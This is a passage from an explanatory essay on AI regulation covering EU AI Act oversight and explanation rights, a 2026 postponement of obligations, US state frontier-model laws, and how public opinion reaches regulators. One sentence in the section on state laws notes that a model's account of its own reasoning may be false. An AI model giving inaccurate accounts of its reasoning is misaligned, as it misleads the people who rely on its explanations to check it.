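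Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to a machine. When police use AI to identify people remotely by their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so it falls short of Ben Green's proposal that agencies prove their oversight works before adopting an algorithm.

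Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they believe has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the right applies even if a human took part in the decision.

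The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover most of the systems that could kill someone by malfunctioning. It applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, except safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A sepsis alarm would usually be high-risk as a medical device under Annex I, so patients would have no right under this article to learn why it did not go off, whereas a rejected job applicant would have a right to an explanation.

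In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed much of this. Articles 13 and 14 will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Machinery will get AI requirements through its own law, but medical devices remain under the high-risk rules (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*).

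The amendment did not change Article 86, so the right to an explanation formally began on 2 August 2026. Its practical effect before December 2027 is unclear, because the provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then, and neither does the developer's duty to give the deployer the information needed for an explanation. An employer who receives a request might therefore dispute whether the right applies yet, or have little information to give.

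The amendment also gives companies a reason to leave old systems as they are. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin has to meet them only if its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If a company sells one unit before the rules begin, it can go on selling the same model. A private hospital could therefore buy an alarm in 2029 that has never met Articles 13 and 14, if its design has not changed significantly. Medical device law would still apply to the alarm. European manufacturers may find it cheaper to leave their systems unchanged, whereas American ones can get changes authorised in advance on condition that they test them.

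The same law weakens a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to choose competent overseers, but that duty also starts on the later dates.

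### US state laws on frontier models

Lawmakers have no test for a frontier model's catastrophic risks that is as direct as road-testing a car at a junction or checking a sepsis alarm against the patient's later record. Three US states instead rely mainly on what developers publish and report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

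New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

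None of the three laws requires a developer to explain individual outputs, which seems right for the dangers they address. A user might learn why a chatbot recommended one recipe over another and still not know whether it would help someone make a weapon. A model's account of its own reasoning may also be false, and a developer required to supply millions of them could comply without making anybody safer.

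Published frameworks have a different weakness. Each developer writes its own, so a company can keep its promises by promising little. Outsiders can at least compare frameworks and criticise the weak ones, and employees can cite a published commitment when a company breaks it. An auditor makes broken promises harder to hide, but one who checks only whether a developer followed its framework can't tell us whether the framework was good enough. Incident reports provide evidence that the developer didn't choose, but they come after something has gone wrong, and a model's first serious incident might be the one the law was supposed to prevent.

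### Why some rules require explanations

Lawmakers may require explanations less because the public wants them than for practical reasons, such as helping people contest decisions or helping engineers and operators find faults. If public demand were the main reason, we would expect the strongest requirements for high-stakes uses, where people in Nussberger's surveys rated explanations as most important. We would also expect the explanations to go to members of the public, but under the rules they mostly go to someone else.

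| Rules | Who gets an explanation | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for software that advises doctors | The doctor | Checking a recommendation before acting on it |
| EASA's approach to aviation | Engineers, investigators and operators | Finding faults and using the system safely |
| British draft principles for self-driving vehicles | Nobody, under the principles themselves | – |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | Interpreting the output and using it appropriately |
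| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected by a decision | Exercising their rights |
| State laws on frontier models | Nobody, for individual outputs | – |

Only Article 86 gives ordinary members of the public a right to an explanation, which, according to the Act's preamble, should give them a basis for exercising their rights. This purpose also makes sense of the exclusions. A rejected applicant can use an explanation to appeal, but a family whose heating failed because of a faulty control system mainly needs an engineer to repair it. EASA's interest in explanations is hard to attribute to the AI Act alone, because the agency was working on explainability several years before the Act became law.

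In Britain, the argument from public trust did not persuade the government to include explainability in its safety principles for automated vehicles. In 2025, the government proposed leaving out explainability, cyber resilience and the ability to drive without human monitoring, and invited comments. The Department for Transport's summary of the responses, *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that 61% of the 61 respondents who answered this question agreed with this approach and 26% disagreed. Those who wanted explainability in the principles mostly argued that people need to understand why a car behaved as it did before they will trust it. The government still left it out, arguing that other parts of the framework could deal with it better. The respondents were not typical members of the public, since 65 of the 80 who took part were organisations.

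Public demand and contestability overlap as reasons for requiring explanations. The British jurors valued explanations most where people could use them to challenge a decision, and Article 86 of the AI Act requires them in roughly the same cases. Legislators may have been responding to a public view that distinguishes between cases more than ratings of "importance" suggest, or they may have reached the same conclusion themselves. The Act's aim of promoting "human-centric and trustworthy AI" shows that they also considered trust, but its preamble gives the official reasons for the law, which may not be why legislators voted for it.

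Human oversight is more likely to be a rule that follows lay intuition. It is extremely popular, and Article 14 requires it for every kind of high-risk system, even though people often make a good machine less accurate. But engineers fitted emergency stops to dangerous machines long before anyone polled the public about AI, so the requirement also has an older and more practical source.

### How public opinion reaches the rules

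Lay beliefs are easiest to observe reaching regulators through public consultation. Before drafting its safety principles for self-driving vehicles, the British government paid for six workshops with drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. In the resulting report, the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), 84 people chose the type of information they would trust most to show that a self-driving vehicle is safe.

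| Most trusted information | People |
|---|---|
| Independent certification or audit | 35 |
| Real-world collision, injury or death figures | 16 |
| Comparison with a careful and competent driver | 11 |
| Performance in difficult or rare situations | 8 |
| Clear explanations of how the system works and handles risk | 6 |
| Experience from public trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

Only six chose explanations, though a person who put certification first might still have wanted an explanation. Participants distrusted information directly from manufacturers. Many also asked for videos of the cars dealing with difficult situations, and one group said that "seeing is believing". Videos can be misleading, because a company can choose which ones to release.

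The workshops may also have changed the opinions they were meant to discover. The share of participants who considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9% beforehand to 72.6% afterwards. During the sessions, participants saw a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above average, and they generally accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. Some of the increase therefore probably reflects a new understanding of the phrase. Even then, participants disagreed about what it meant. One thought half of all drivers already met the standard, while others wanted the cars to match the top 5%.

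The workshop participants described good driving through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and hardly ever through casualty statistics. The government built its draft principles around behaviour too, and cited the workshops in support. It also chose behaviour because an examiner can test it before a car goes on sale, and because organisations that responded to the earlier call for evidence had described good driving in the same way.

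The government did not follow public opinion on how safe the cars should be. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a survey in which 36.8% of respondents would use a vehicle as safe as a competent and careful driver, 56.5% would use a slightly safer one, and about three in four would use a much safer one. DG Cities, which also helped to run the workshops, concluded that vehicles would have to be safer than a competent and careful driver to win public support. The government kept that driver as its standard because nobody had defined a measurable higher one, and because it wanted to match the international rules and avoid delaying cars that might save lives. Lay opinion seems to have had most influence where it agreed with what officials could test.

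Legislators can also misjudge what voters want. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, found that American state politicians of both parties thought their constituents were considerably more conservative than they were. That study did not cover AI. Polls on AI audits are harder to misread because so many people support them, but popularity alone can't explain the state laws, since California and New York legislated on the same subject as Illinois without requiring annual audits.

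### What officials themselves believe

Officials may share lay intuitions, but few studies test this directly. The Dutch civil servants who deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert were judging teachers, not the safety of a machine. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). Many of the policymakers felt poorly informed and unprepared to make decisions about AI. These officials might well rely on the same cues as everyone else, such as who vouches for a system, but the survey did not test this.

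Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy, in a field experiment described in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. Emails that told a story prompted about as much engagement as those that offered expert information. This suggests that a vivid account of one patient whom an alarm failed could get as much of a legislator's attention as a good study of thousands. But engagement here meant actions such as clicking on a link, which don't show how a legislator would vote.

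None of these studies asked officials to choose between a clear explanation and a better test result, or tested whether an impressive certificate made them overlook a missing error rate. The people who approve medical devices and aircraft are also specialists, so local councillors' answers may not predict theirs. For now, we have to infer regulators' beliefs mostly from the rules they write, which also reflect industry lobbying, older laws and what an agency has the resources to check.
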